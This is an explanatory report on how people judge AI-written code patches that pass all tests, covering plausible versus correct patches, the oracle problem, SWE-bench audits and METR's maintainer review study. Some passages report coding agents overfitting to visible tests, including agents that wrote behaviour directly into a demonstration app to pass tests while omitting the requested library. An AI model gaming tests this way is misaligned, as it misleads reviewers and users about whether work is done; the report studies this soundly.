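# Human judgement of AI-written code that passes every available test

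## What a passed test shows and what it leaves open

Software teams decide whether to accept a code change mainly from the results of automated tests and the judgement of someone who has read the change. A growing share of changes comes from coding agents, AI systems that read a codebase, edit it, run programs and submit a change with little or no human help. An agent can cheaply write many solutions to the same task, and often several pass every test the project has. The test results then give no reason to prefer one of these solutions to another, so people have to work out by other means which of them does what the task required.

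SWE-bench, a benchmark published in 2023, tests whether agents can resolve real problem reports ("issues") from the code-hosting site GitHub. The best model at the time resolved 1.96% of them. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the figure is now above 70% on a subset of 500 human-checked issues. It also cites a collection of 13,000 real working sessions, in 37% of which agents wrote virtually all the code that developers committed.

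### From test to merge

A test is a short program that runs part of the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A test suite is a collection of tests. When a user reports a bug, a developer can write a reproduction test, which fails on the old code and passes once the bug is fixed. Regression tests pass on the old code and should still pass after the change; a failure suggests that the change broke something that used to work. Benchmark builders call these two kinds of test fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass.

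The set of edits an agent proposes is called a patch. It becomes a pull request when it is submitted for review, and merging it means accepting it into the main version of the code. The project's maintainers decide whether to merge, and they can set conditions in advance. According to GitHub's *Managing protected branches*, a project can block merging until the automated checks succeed and a set number of reviewers approve. Another setting, described in GitHub's *About protected branches*, cancels an approval if the code changes afterwards. For pull requests from GitHub's own agent, Copilot, GitHub's *Review Copilot output* warns users that their own approval does not count towards the number a project requires, so a second person has to review the code.

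### Plausible and correct patches

A patch is plausible if it passes a stated test suite, and correct if it does what the requirement demands, including on inputs that no test covers. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* that the suite needs to be stated because a patch can be plausible under one suite and fail a broader one.

Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, describes a case from Django, a framework for building websites. Django has an object that passes text on to an output stream, and its flush method, which should push any waiting text out at once, had no effect. The model Qwen3-Coder-30B added a flush to the write method but left the flush method broken. The official test writes a line, calls flush, writes another line, and then checks whether the underlying stream has received a flush at any point.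 The patch passed because each write had triggered a flush. When Gao cleared the record of flushes after a write and called flush on its own, nothing reached the stream. The patch also crashed on output objects that can write but cannot flush, which had worked before. A second model, Devstral, repaired the flush method properly and got the same result on the official test. This is one patch on one issue, so it doesn't show how common the problem is, but it does show that a pass may not distinguish a correct repair from one that leaves the fault in place.

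The Django patch is a false acceptance, in which a wrong solution passes. False rejection is the opposite error, in which a correct solution fails. According to Wu and colleagues, this usually happens when a test depends on a detail of the human-written solution, such as a function name or error message, and a patch solves the problem differently. Adding stricter tests to reduce false acceptances can easily increase false rejections.

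### Two programs for one request

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, offers an example small enough to examine completely. A user asks for a program that takes a list of integers and removes duplicates. One reading keeps a single copy of each number. Another drops every number that occurs more than once. In the programming language Python, each reading takes one line:

```
def keep_one(numbers):
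    return list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))

def drop_repeated(numbers):
    return [x for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1]
```

| Input | `keep_one` | `drop_repeated` |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3] | [1, 2, 3] | [1, 2, 3] |
| [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] | [1, 2, 3, 4] | [1, 3, 4] |

The two programs give the same output for every list without a repeated element, since neither has anything to remove. A thousand tests with such lists are therefore no more useful than one for choosing between the programs. A coverage report, which counts the lines of code that the tests execute, wouldn't reveal that the tests are inadequate, because the list [1, 2, 3] already executes every line of both functions. A tester needs a distinguishing input, one on which the programs behave differently, which here means a list with a repeated element.

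The distinguishing input shows that the two programs disagree, but someone still has to know whether [1, 2, 3, 4] or [1, 3, 4] is the right answer, and the request doesn't specify which. Lahiri observes that a language model will typically write the first program. A user who wanted the second will then receive code that looks right but is silently wrong.

### How a pass rate hides errors

Suppose an agent produces 100 candidates, of which 60 are correct. All 60 pass the tests, and so do 15 of the 40 wrong ones. The tests catch most of the wrong candidates, but if the team accepts every candidate that passes, a fifth of what it accepts (15 of 75) will be defective, and the test results won't show which ones.

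Running the same tests again will give the same results, so the same 75 will pass, unless a test depends on timing or chance. More generally, Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that if a check always accepts or always rejects a given candidate, a majority vote over any number of repeated checks has the same error rates as a single check.

The one-in-five figure also depends on who is taking the tests. Keep the suite as it is, so that 37.5% of wrong candidates get through, and move to harder tasks on which only 20 candidates in 100 are correct. Now 20 correct and 30 wrong candidates pass. Three fifths of the accepted code is wrong, although nobody has touched a single test. Iyengar gives the formula behind both results. If p is the share of candidates that are correct, τ the chance that a correct one passes and f the chance that a wrong one passes, then the share of passing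 candidates that are correct is

τp / (τp + f(1 − p)).

In the first case this comes to 0.60/0.75, or 80%.

Generating more candidates raises the chance of submitting a correct one, but only up to a limit. Suppose the agent writes N candidates for each task and submits one picked at random from those that pass. With the same numbers, and if the candidates are independent and every task is equally hard, the chance of submitting a correct one is 0.8 × (1 − 0.25^N). That is 60% for one candidate, 75% for two and just under 79% for three. It never exceeds 80%, because extra candidates make it more likely that something passes but don't make a passing candidate more likely to be correct. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so extra candidates help less than the formula predicts. Iyengar calculates that, on one set of 128 mathematics problems, a model's average success rate implied that ten tries would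 produce a correct answer 96% of the time. The true figure was 61%, because there were 44 problems that the model almost never solved.

Different tests can raise the limit on what passing shows. If the candidates stay fixed, adding a test can only shrink the set that passes. Wu and colleagues note that whether the new rejections are correct depends on whether the added test's expected result is right.

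### Why many passed tests do not bound the failure rate

Passing enough tests can put a statistical limit on how often a program fails. If the program fails on a fraction q of inputs in real use, and a tester draws n inputs independently from that use, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − q)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives about 3/n. A program with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all n tests, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. Passing 300 tests gives a limit of about 1 in 100, and passing 3,000 gives about 1 in 1,000.

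Engineers have used this reasoning where it holds. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) discusses software that shuts down a nuclear reactor when its sensors detect danger. The target was at most one failure per 1,000 demands, and claiming this with 99% confidence requires 4,603 consecutive failure-free demands. All parties accepted that the utility company's simulator produced demands statistically representative of real ones, and that they could tell in each case whether the software had responded correctly.

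The number is meaningful only if both conditions hold. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) describe a case of 3,000 tests without a failure, only six of which cover one rare class of input. If that class makes up 0.2% of real use, as it did of the tests, the upper limit on the probability of failure is 0.1%. If it makes up about 10%, the limit rises to roughly 4%.

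An ordinary test suite is much further from a random sample than that. Developers write tests for the cases they thought of and the bugs they have already met, so 500 passing tests do not show that the failure rate is below 0.6%. Generating the inputs at random does not solve this either. Suppose a tester checks the remove-duplicates programs on 10,000 lists of five integers, each drawn at random from one to a million. About one such list in 100,000 contains a repeat, so there is a 90% chance that none of the 10,000 lists has one and that both programs pass every test. The formula would then give a failure rate below 0.03%. But people use such a function because their lists contain repeats, and the wrong program fails on all of those lists.

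Coding agents add a difficulty because they run the tests while they work and use the failures to revise the code until it passes. Littlewood and Wright, discussing a setting without AI, observe that a system repeatedly tested on new runs of 4,603 demands would eventually pass even if nobody ever fixed a fault. Their rule therefore takes earlier failures into account. If a system fails on the 1,000th demand and is repaired, it must then complete 5,635 demands without failure. An agent's final "all tests passed" includes no such adjustment, and the agent has already used those tests to shape the code. Wu and colleagues therefore hold that a test used in this way still belongs in the record but no longer counts as unseen evidence.

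Experiments support them, at least for the set-ups tried so far. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025), a model revised 220 patches that had failed a set of visible, machine-generated tests. After revision, 22 passed those tests, but 14 of the 22 failed the benchmark's hidden tests. So the revision helped, but only about a third as much as the visible tests suggested.

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library, and scored the work on 222 tests that ran through a small demonstration app. Six runs without access to the tests scored between 148 and 189. In eleven other runs the agents ran the tests themselves, seeing only each test's name and whether it passed, and all eleven scored 221 or 222. But in seven of the eleven, at least one of four main parts of the library was missing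 or unused, and the agent had written the behaviour straight into the demonstration app. One run scored 221 with no library at all. In another, the researchers disabled the library's column-resizing code and all 29 resizing tests still passed. The study covers a single task and only 18 runs. With access to the tests, the agents reproduced more of the table's behaviour, but they often failed to deliver the complete reusable library they had been asked for, which no test checked.

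### The oracle problem

The reactor engineers also had the advantage of knowing what the right response was. Testing researchers call the source of that knowledge an oracle, which can be an assertion in a test, a reference program or a person. Elaine Weyuker argued in *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982) that the field took oracles for granted. Many programs have no oracle, or their output takes an extraordinary amount of time to check, and Weyuker called such programs non-testable.

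*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015), the standard survey, defines the oracle problem as the challenge of telling desired behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. By then, researchers had spent nearly four decades on generating test inputs automatically, and comparatively little time on how to determine what the program should do with them. The survey compares real oracles with an imaginary one, the "ground truth", which always gives the right answer. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right, which rules out false acceptance, and complete if it accepts everything that is right, which rules out false rejection. In general, testers cannot build an oracle that is both. Lahiri uses "sound" and "complete" the other way round for specifications, which is a good reason to prefer the plainer terms "false acceptance" and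 "false rejection".

Barr and colleagues sort the available oracles by where the knowledge of correct behaviour comes from. It may come from an earlier version of the program, its documentation, or a specification, which is a statement of what the code should do, if someone has written one precisely enough for a machine to check. Some knowledge needs no such source, since a crash is almost always a fault. None of these oracles helps with the two remove-duplicates programs, because neither program crashes, there is no earlier version, and the only specification is the ambiguous sentence that caused the problem. An AI system could write a more exact specification, but someone would have to check it, and Lahiri concludes that the user is the only oracle for whether a specification is correct.

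Agents are not yet good substitutes for that person, even when the requirements are explicit. Wang and colleagues had ten agents build 73 software features in successive stages. They gave the agents written requirements for each stage but did not tell them whether the previous stage had worked. The agents passed 62.7% of first stages but delivered only 28.5% of the complete features. In about 95% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error.

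Barr and colleagues describe people as the final source of oracle information, meaning information about whether a program behaves correctly, when nothing else is adequate. Human verdicts take time, and their quality depends on what the person has to look at. In one set of experiments they cite, people judged test cases faster and more accurately when the inputs resembled real language instead of random characters. An adjudication is a person's judgement of whether code meets the requirement in a case the tests do not settle. Wu and colleagues want evaluators to record it separately from the test result, with "uncertain" as a permitted answer.

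Any procedure that relies on adjudication has to settle who decides, by what standard, and what sends a case to them. This is easy for the remove-duplicates request. The user decides, based on what they meant, and the case reaches them because two passing programs return different results for the input [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. In a large project, the person who wrote the request may have left, and the reviewer may have only a two-line description to go on. If nobody has found an input on which passing programs differ, there may be no sign that anyone needs to make a decision.

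## Developers and researchers re-examine program repairs that passed

### Early repair tools exploited weak tests

Incorrect patches that pass every test existed before coding agents. In the early 2010s, researchers in automated program repair built tools that fixed bugs without a language model. GenProg, one of the first, took a buggy program and its tests, made many variants by deleting and inserting statements, and kept altering them until one passed every test. Its developers counted that variant as a repair.

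Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the archived patches of GenProg and two similar tools, and judged between 92% and 98% of them wrong, depending on the tool. Most had the same effect as deleting a feature, which can be enough to pass when the tests only check that a crash has gone. The team also wrote Kali, a tool that only deletes suspect statements, and it performed about as well as GenProg. Some of the test set-ups were also faulty. Wu and colleagues note that the set-up for PHP used the patched interpreter to help decide whether its own tests had passed.

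In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) withheld a second set of tests from the repair tools and used it to evaluate the patches. On the small programs they studied, tools given better tests produced patches that did better on the withheld tests. Many patches still passed the first set and failed the second, and novice programmers wrote patches with the same problem.

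### Thirty-five developers judge 189 patches

After these studies, researchers who built a repair tool would often label its patches correct or incorrect themselves by comparing them with the human fixes, although they had an interest in the result. Le, Bao and colleagues (2018), in *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, checked such labels against the judgement of outsiders. They recruited 35 professional developers with an average of 3.5 years' experience, 33 of them from two software companies. Five developers judged each of 189 patches, which eight repair tools had generated for bugs in real Java projects.

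A web page showed the developers the tool's patch and the human fix, with links to the source files, the failing tests and their output. The developers judged whether the tool's patch was "semantically equivalent to the correct patch", meaning that the two would behave alike, by answering yes, no or "I don't know".

All five developers agreed on 118 patches (62%), calling 95 incorrect and 23 correct. On another 37, the only dissenting answer was "I don't know". The developers contradicted one another on the remaining 34, but a majority agreed on a verdict for all but two of the 189 patches. The average kappa between pairs of developers was 0.69, where 0 means people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 means they always agree. That counts as "substantial" agreement on one common scale and "fair" on another.

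The tool authors' own labels matched the panel's majority verdict on 166 of 187 patches. Of the other 21, the authors had accepted ten that the panel rejected, rejected two that the panel accepted, and left nine undecided. Their labels were therefore mostly sound, and their errors tended to be in accepting bad patches rather than rejecting good ones, although twelve cases are only weak evidence of that tendency.

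Le and colleagues then asked 11 developers who had voted against a majority to look at the patch again, without telling them they had been outvoted. Eight replied, and five of them switched to the majority's answer. Some of the original disagreement therefore came from haste or oversight. The researchers didn't ask anyone in the majority to look again, so the follow-up can't show how many of them would also have changed their minds.

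Agreement among judges who don't maintain the project shows that competent outsiders usually reach the same conclusion about whether two patches match, which makes the labels repeatable. It doesn't show that the human fix was a good standard, and five people reading the same code can all miss the same thing. Le and colleagues defend the use of outsiders by saying that the original developers would have been hard to recruit, since some of the fixes dated from 2006, and might have forgotten the details. They also argue that the patches were small enough for an outsider to compare.

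One patch shows the limits of that defence. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (Ye, Martinez and Monperrus, 2019) traces the labels given to a patch that three tools had independently produced for a charting library. The bug concerned the stored minimum and maximum of a series of data points. The human fix resets them when the program copies the series, while the tools' patch recalculates them when the program adds a point. One tool's team had called the patch correct, another's had called it incorrect, and the third's had not decided. Le and colleagues' panel voted it incorrect. Ye and colleagues then discussed it by email with the two tool teams that had not accepted it, and both agreed it was correct, so the question was again settled by researchers rather than the library's maintainers.

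### Generated tests find ten wrong labels

Ye and colleagues also looked for errors in existing labels automatically. They collected 638 patches from 14 repair tools. The tools' developers had labelled 257 of them correct and 381 incorrect. For each bug, Ye and colleagues used a test generator on the human-fixed program and recorded that program's behaviour as the expected result. They then ran the tests, almost 4.5 million of them, on the tools' patches. A failed test meant that the patch behaved differently from the human fix.

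Of the 257 patches labelled correct, 160 had the same code as the human fix, and no test failed on those. Among the other 97, the tests revealed 16 discrepancies. The researchers examined each by hand and concluded that ten came from wrong labels and six were false alarms. The people who had assigned those ten labels accepted every correction.

Two of the wrong labels belonged to patches for the same bug in a text-formatting library. The human fix adds a statement that moves the program to the next character, but only when it has just read a quotation mark. A tool called CapGen inserted the identical statement one line too early in one patch and two in the other, so it ran whether or not there was a quotation mark. The patched program ran out of memory on ten of the generated inputs. The people who built CapGen had read both patches and seen nothing wrong, which is understandable because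 the right statement was almost in the right place.

The false alarms had several causes. One test set a tolerance for numerical error to about −1,397. A tolerance has to be positive, but the code didn't specify this for the generator. Another test failed on a difference in the last digits of 15.104412573075516. Two failed because the program raised the right error from a different function. In the last two cases the human fix was imperfect, and one of the tools' patches was arguably better, since it reported an invalid number that the human fix silently ignored.

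The generated tests therefore helped find inputs that a reader had overlooked, but someone still had to decide whether each input was legitimate and whether the human fix handled it properly. The tests also missed 107 of the 381 patches labelled incorrect.

### PatchDiff compares agents' patches with the human fix

Researchers asked the same questions again when agents began to solve large parts of SWE-bench. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined 877 plausible patches that three agent systems had written for SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of 500 tasks.

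Wang and colleagues began with tests that already existed. The benchmark saves effort by running only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. Wang and colleagues ran every test file in each project, on both the agent's patch and the reference patch (the human fix that the project merged). They discarded tests of coding style and tests with unstable results. Of the 877 agent patches, 68 (7.8%) failed at least one test that the reference patch passed. One of these changed how Django encoded session data in an old format, and the existing decoder could no longer read the result. A test in a file that the benchmark never ran caught the error.

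The researchers built a tool called PatchDiff to look for differences that no existing test would reveal. It finds functions that the developers' tests call directly and that either were changed by the patch or call changed code. For up to ten of these functions per patch, it gives a language model both versions of the code and asks for tests that pass on one and fail on the other. It runs each test 20 times on each version and keeps it only if one version passes all 20 runs and the other fails at least once. PatchDiff found a distinguishing test for 260 patches, nearly 30% of the total. The wider developer tests had caught only 45 of those, so 215 were new.

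The model behind PatchDiff was GPT-4o-mini, a small one even at the time. A stronger model might well find more differences.

A patch that differs from the reference patch isn't necessarily wrong, so as a last step the researchers manually judged a sample of 77 of the 260 patches. For each one, a researcher read the issue, both patches and the test results, and counted the patch as correct if it did what the issue required without introducing errors. When a case was ambiguous, a second researcher discussed it with the first until they agreed. They found 22 patches incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51.

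Half of the 22 incorrect patches had passed every developer test. Of all 22, eleven fixed the issue but broke something else, and six fixed it only for some inputs. The four correct patches were false alarms of the kind Ye and colleagues had encountered. In two cases the reference patch contained changes unrelated to the issue, and in the other two the test used an input the program was never meant to handle.

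### Why "uncertain" was the commonest verdict

One of the incorrect patches concerned SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. SymPy does not allow points with imaginary coordinates, but a user reported that it also rejected ordinary points when they switched off automatic evaluation. With evaluation off, the check for an imaginary part always came out true, even for integers. The reference patch corrected the check. The agent's patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off, which fixed the user's example but also allowed a point with the coordinates *i* and 1. PatchDiff produced that input, which the reference patch rejected. The judges could call the agent's patch incorrect because the library had an established rule against such points, and nothing in the issue suggested dropping it.

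They had no such rule for a patch to the plotting library Matplotlib. A user had tried to save a figure with Python's "pickle" mechanism, which turns an object into data that a program can store and load later. This failed because one of the objects to be saved held a link to its canvas, the drawing surface in a desktop window, and Python cannot pickle the canvas. The agent's patch set the link to "None" before saving and left it that way after loading, a common way to deal with the problem. The reference patch stopped storing the link and made the program look up the canvas whenever it needed it, so the canvas remained available after loading.

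Both patches fix the reported error, but they differ on whether a reloaded object should be able to reach its canvas. The old behaviour gives no reason to prefer the reference patch, because the old code crashed and there was no earlier reloaded figure to compare with. Wang and colleagues found no requirement either way in the issue or the repository, so they recorded the other patch as uncertain.

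They give the same explanation for the other uncertain cases, that the two patches differ in details the issue doesn't specify. Such cases were likely in this sample because all 77 patches had passed the benchmark's tests and then differed from the reference on some further input. The developers hadn't thought to test most of these inputs, and people who don't think to test a case often don't describe it either. The wording of the question also mattered. Le and colleagues had asked whether two patches were equivalent. Taken literally, the answer is "no" for all 77, because a repeatable test distinguishes each patch from its reference. Asking whether a patch meets the requirement is closer to what a project needs to know, but that question has no answer when the requirement doesn't cover the case.

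These undecided cases have a large effect on the main result. Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of all the plausible patches were incorrect. They assume that the 183 patches they didn't inspect resemble the 77 they did, which gives about 74 incorrect patches among the 260. They then add 23 that failed the developer tests but that PatchDiff didn't flag. This estimate counts every uncertain patch as acceptable, and counting them all as incorrect would raise it to about 31%. Nobody inspected the 594 patches that passed both automatic checks, so neither figure allows for faults among them.

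### Would better tests make the human judges unnecessary?

One could reasonably reply that the judges were needed because the tests were weak, so the remedy is to write better tests. Wang and colleagues themselves point out that a test that captures a fault will reject every later patch with the same fault, while a manual verdict applies to one patch. Two projects have tried writing better tests for SWE-bench.

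*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write additional tests and ran them on the reference patch and on agents' patches that had passed. In one case, the issue asked for a curve-fitting function in the charting library seaborn to handle missing values in its lists of *x* and *y* values. The benchmark's test had values missing from both lists. One agent's patch removed the missing values from each list separately and raised an error if the lists then had different lengths, so it failed a new test in which only *x* had a missing value. The issue made the correct behaviour clear in this case, so a better test was enough to show that the patch was wrong.

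UTBoost found 36 tasks with inadequate tests, 26 of them in SWE-bench Verified, which 93 developers had already screened for OpenAI. It also found that the program that read the benchmark's test logs could not handle a test name spread over two lines. In one Django task, the program had recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. With the new tests and a repaired log reader, Yu and colleagues identified 176 wrongly accepted patches in one subset of the benchmark and 169 in Verified. Whenever the reference patch and an agent's patch gave different results, two of the authors reviewed the case and had to agree that the original tests were at fault.

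Boxi Yu, who led that work, went much further in a second project, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5 first wrote tests from the issue, the reference patch and the existing tests, then added more for any related code that the tests had not yet run. Next, it wrote altered versions of the reference patch that contained a subtle fault but still passed, and added tests to catch them. To limit false rejections, it rewrote tests that depended on incidental details of the reference patch. It also loosened tests that failed on altered versions that three models had voted equivalent to the original.

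Even after these precautions, the researchers inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks by hand and found that in 53 tasks, some tests were tied to the reference patch's own behaviour. They revised or removed those tests. The paper reports this as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but the figure is the share of tasks with faulty tests. Nobody counted how many valid patches those tests would have rejected.

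The revised tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, about one in five. The UTBoost tests rejected only 105 of the same patches. Under the revised tests, the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the agent dropped from first place to fifth. Excluding the 53 problem tasks reduces the revised tests' rejections to 1,683, so nearly a quarter came from tasks whose tests had at first been too narrow.

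It is harder to say how many of the 2,184 patches are really wrong. Two authors sorted 100 of them by cause, finding 47 with faulty logic, 35 incomplete fixes and 18 with smaller faults such as a mishandled boundary value. The published categories don't include valid alternatives or undecided cases. PatchDiff's judges also examined patches that had passed the official tests and failed new ones, and they were undecided about two thirds of them. The SWE-ABS tests may have been better at finding real faults, but the two groups also chose from different sets of verdicts, and the published numbers aren't enough to separate these explanations.

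In the main example in *SWE-ABS*, a Django issue asked for a change in how Django passes a database password to another program. The reference patch converts the password to text first, because the receiving function accepts only text. The official test used a text password. Yu and colleagues added a test with a numeric password, and 25 patches that lacked the conversion failed it. They regard this as a clear error, and the crash would affect anyone with a numeric password. But the issue, as they summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, and the evidence that these should work comes from the reference patch, so a stricter judge might have called the 25 patches uncertain.

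More recent evidence suggests that AI-written tests are still far from reliable on their own. In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to write tests for 619 issues, then ran those tests on 82,579 patches that they had labelled as correct or wrong using each benchmark's official tests. Tests from the best configuration, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, rejected 89% of the wrong patches but accepted only 50% of the correct ones. They both reproduced the problem and classified every patch correctly for only 9% of the issues.

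Some of those apparent mistakes also arise because the issue leaves details unspecified. In a task from the web server Caddy, a user wanted a global setting to accept several network addresses. The agent's tests ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, and required an error when the setting was empty, which the official tests don't. Lu and colleagues note that the issue specifies neither. Whoever wrote the official tests chose to check the order, and the agent could not have learned this from the issue.

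Better tests reduce the work people have to do. They catch faults like the one in seaborn for a few dollars a task. Someone still has to decide disputed cases, but a test can then check any number of later patches against the decision. UTBoost, SWE-ABS and PatchDiff also need a reference patch to determine the expected behaviour, and Wu and colleagues point out that an open issue doesn't have one yet.

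### Keeping a record of how people decided

Wu and colleagues published an audit of 33 studies and benchmarks in November 2026. To address these problems, they propose recording an "evidence profile" that covers five things with every verdict on a patch. The table below applies this profile to the Matplotlib patch.

| Dimension | What the record would contain for the Matplotlib patch |
|---|---|
| Where the test came from and who saw it | A language model wrote it after the repair, with both patches in view; the agent had no access to it |
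| Behaviour covered | What happens to the canvas when a program saves and reloads a figure |
| Source of the expected result | The reference patch |
| How the test ran | 20 runs on each version; one version passed every time, the other failed at least once |
| How people reached the verdict | Uncertain; the issue does not say whether the canvas should remain available |

The five entries do not add up to a score, and a strong entry in one row can't make up for a weak one in another. For example, a test may run flawlessly 20 times and still check for a result that nobody required.

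For the last row, the proposal is to record the input that exposed the difference, the part of the requirement that the reviewer relied on, the verdict, the reviewer's confidence, and any disagreement between reviewers. Uncertain patches should keep their own category in the published totals. Wu and colleagues also want benchmark builders to release disputed cases with the reasons for the dispute, because a collection of clear-cut examples leaves out the decisions for which people are most needed. With this record, a reader could recalculate PatchDiff's 11% with the uncertain cases treated differently, or see whether *SWE-ABS* had considered that the 25 Django patches might be acceptable.

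These assessments take time. Le and colleagues needed up to an hour from each of 35 developers to label 189 patches, even though they asked only for a yes or no and an optional comment. Wu and colleagues have not yet measured whether two people would fill in the profile the same way, or whether having it leads to better decisions later.

A benchmark can also leave a case undecided indefinitely, but a project's maintainers have to merge or reject a patch. Matplotlib's maintainers are responsible for deciding how a reloaded figure should handle its canvas.

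## METR asks maintainers whether they would merge passing patches

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, a March 2026 study from the research organisation METR by Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush, reports how four active maintainers judged 296 patches that AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers had to decide whether they would merge each patch, whereas earlier judges had asked whether a patch matched the human fix or met the requirement. A maintainer may refuse code that works but is hard to read or doesn't follow the project's conventions.

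### How the reviews worked

METR recruited the maintainers by cold email. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx, and one on the testing framework pytest. METR paid them an hourly rate, plus a bonus if their peers rated their reviews as high quality. The three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

The patches came from runs that the research group Epoch AI had made with five models: an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The counts for each model add up to 265 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR used them only to check whether the tests were rejecting good work. METR also deleted stray debugging files from the patches, since nobody had told the agents to clean up.

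The researchers mixed 47 randomly chosen human reference patches in with the agents' patches. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. Hiding this matters because a reviewer who knows who wrote a patch may judge the author rather than the code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' performance fixes, cites an analysis of 659,501 pull requests in which past dealings with a project and social ties to its maintainers helped acceptance more than including tests did. The blinding was imperfect, since a maintainer might remember an old patch or recognise a model's style.

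The maintainers worked on GitHub, in private copies of the projects restored to their state at the time of the issue. The patches arrived in batches, and no batch contained two solutions to the same issue. For each patch, the maintainer either accepted it or requested changes, and recorded:

- the main reason for a rejection
- how far the patch had got towards being mergeable, from 0 to 100%
- how long the review took, and how long it would take to write a proper patch from scratch
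- their confidence in the decision, from 1 to 10.

They also wrote comments, as in an ordinary review.

### A third of the human patches failed review

The maintainers accepted 32 of the 47 human patches, or about 68%, although all 47 had passed the tests and maintainers had previously merged them. METR divides each model's acceptance rate by this baseline. For example, if maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. METR doesn't adjust the test scores, because all the human patches pass the tests.

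The division is correct only if maintainers reject mergeable agent patches as often as they rejected the human patches, and never accept a patch they shouldn't. If they wrongly accept one unmergeable patch in ten, an acceptance rate of 34% would mean that 41% of the model's patches were mergeable, rather than 50%. The baseline is also uncertain. Because it comes from only 47 patches, the true figure could be anywhere between about 54% and 80%, and the study's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

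The maintainers approved 68% of the human patches, although all of them had originally been merged. Most of the 15 they rejected seem to have been close to mergeable. On average, the maintainers rated human patches 90% of the way to mergeable, and they rated about 85% of them at 80% or more, so at least half of the rejected patches must have been rated that highly. METR concludes that personal judgement plays a part in the last step before a merge. The rejections may also have happened because project standards had risen since the original merge, or because the reviewers lacked the automated checks they would normally see.

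The study can't separate these explanations because each patch had only one reviewer. Even in scikit-learn, the only project with two maintainers, the researchers split the patches between them. Le and colleagues' panel of outside developers gave five verdicts on every patch, so their rate of agreement could be measured. From METR's results, we can conclude only that a maintainer's request for changes is weak evidence against any single patch, since maintainers requested changes to nearly a third of the patches their projects had actually merged.

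### The size of the gap

On average, the adjusted share of patches that maintainers would merge was 24.2 percentage points below the share that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps differ only because the adjustment divides the merge share by 0.68, so the average rates can be calculated from them.

| Average over the five models | Raw | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
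| Tasks with a patch that passes the tests | 58% | 58% |
| Tasks with a patch that maintainers would merge | 23% | 33% |
| Gap in percentage points | 34.9 | 24.2 |

Maintainers rejected about six in ten of the patches that passed. After the adjustment, the figure is a little over four in ten, which METR rounds to "roughly half". The uncertain baseline changes the size of the gap but doesn't remove it. The adjusted gap would be about 16 points if the true baseline were 54%, and about 29 if it were 80%.

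These figures count every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would have refused. The 31 failed patches, which covered 27 issues, provide a rough check on that. The maintainers found that the tests had rejected a valid patch on one issue. The researchers hadn't picked these patches at random, but correcting for the error made little difference. They also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as a success if its maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to mergeable. The adjusted scores were still about half the test scores, so fussiness over final details can't explain the whole gap.

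The adjusted gap was 18.3 points in scikit-learn, 23.3 in Sphinx and 43.1 in pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so the pytest figure may reflect an unusually demanding project or maintainer.

### Which rejections concern correctness

The maintainers chose among three main reasons for rejecting a patch. "Core functionality" meant the patch didn't resolve the issue or had bugs. "Breaks other code" meant it broke something elsewhere in the project, as the patch to Django's session data had. "Code quality" covered verbose code and departures from the project's standards. A small number of rejections had no recorded reason.

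Only the first two reasons concern correctness. A patch rejected for code quality may fully resolve the issue, so the rejection rate isn't an error rate and shouldn't be compared with the 11% rate of incorrect patches that Wang and colleagues estimated with PatchDiff. Still, The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes the researchers as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors, even though the patches had passed all the benchmark's tests.

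The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests but failed on core functionality. Claude Opus 4 had only slightly more patches accepted than 3.7 Sonnet, but many patches that would previously have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5's code quality was much worse than that of the Claude models.

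Simon Ritter, deputy chief technical officer of the Java company Azul, said in LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) that maintainers rarely rejected a patch for breaking other code, and that good and bad style are a matter of a maintainer's opinion. The baseline gives Ritter some support, but the human patches were subject to the same opinions and did better. The comparison is not entirely fair, because most human developers can revise their work after reviewers comment, while the agents' patches were first attempts.

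### Three patches from METR's 2025 study

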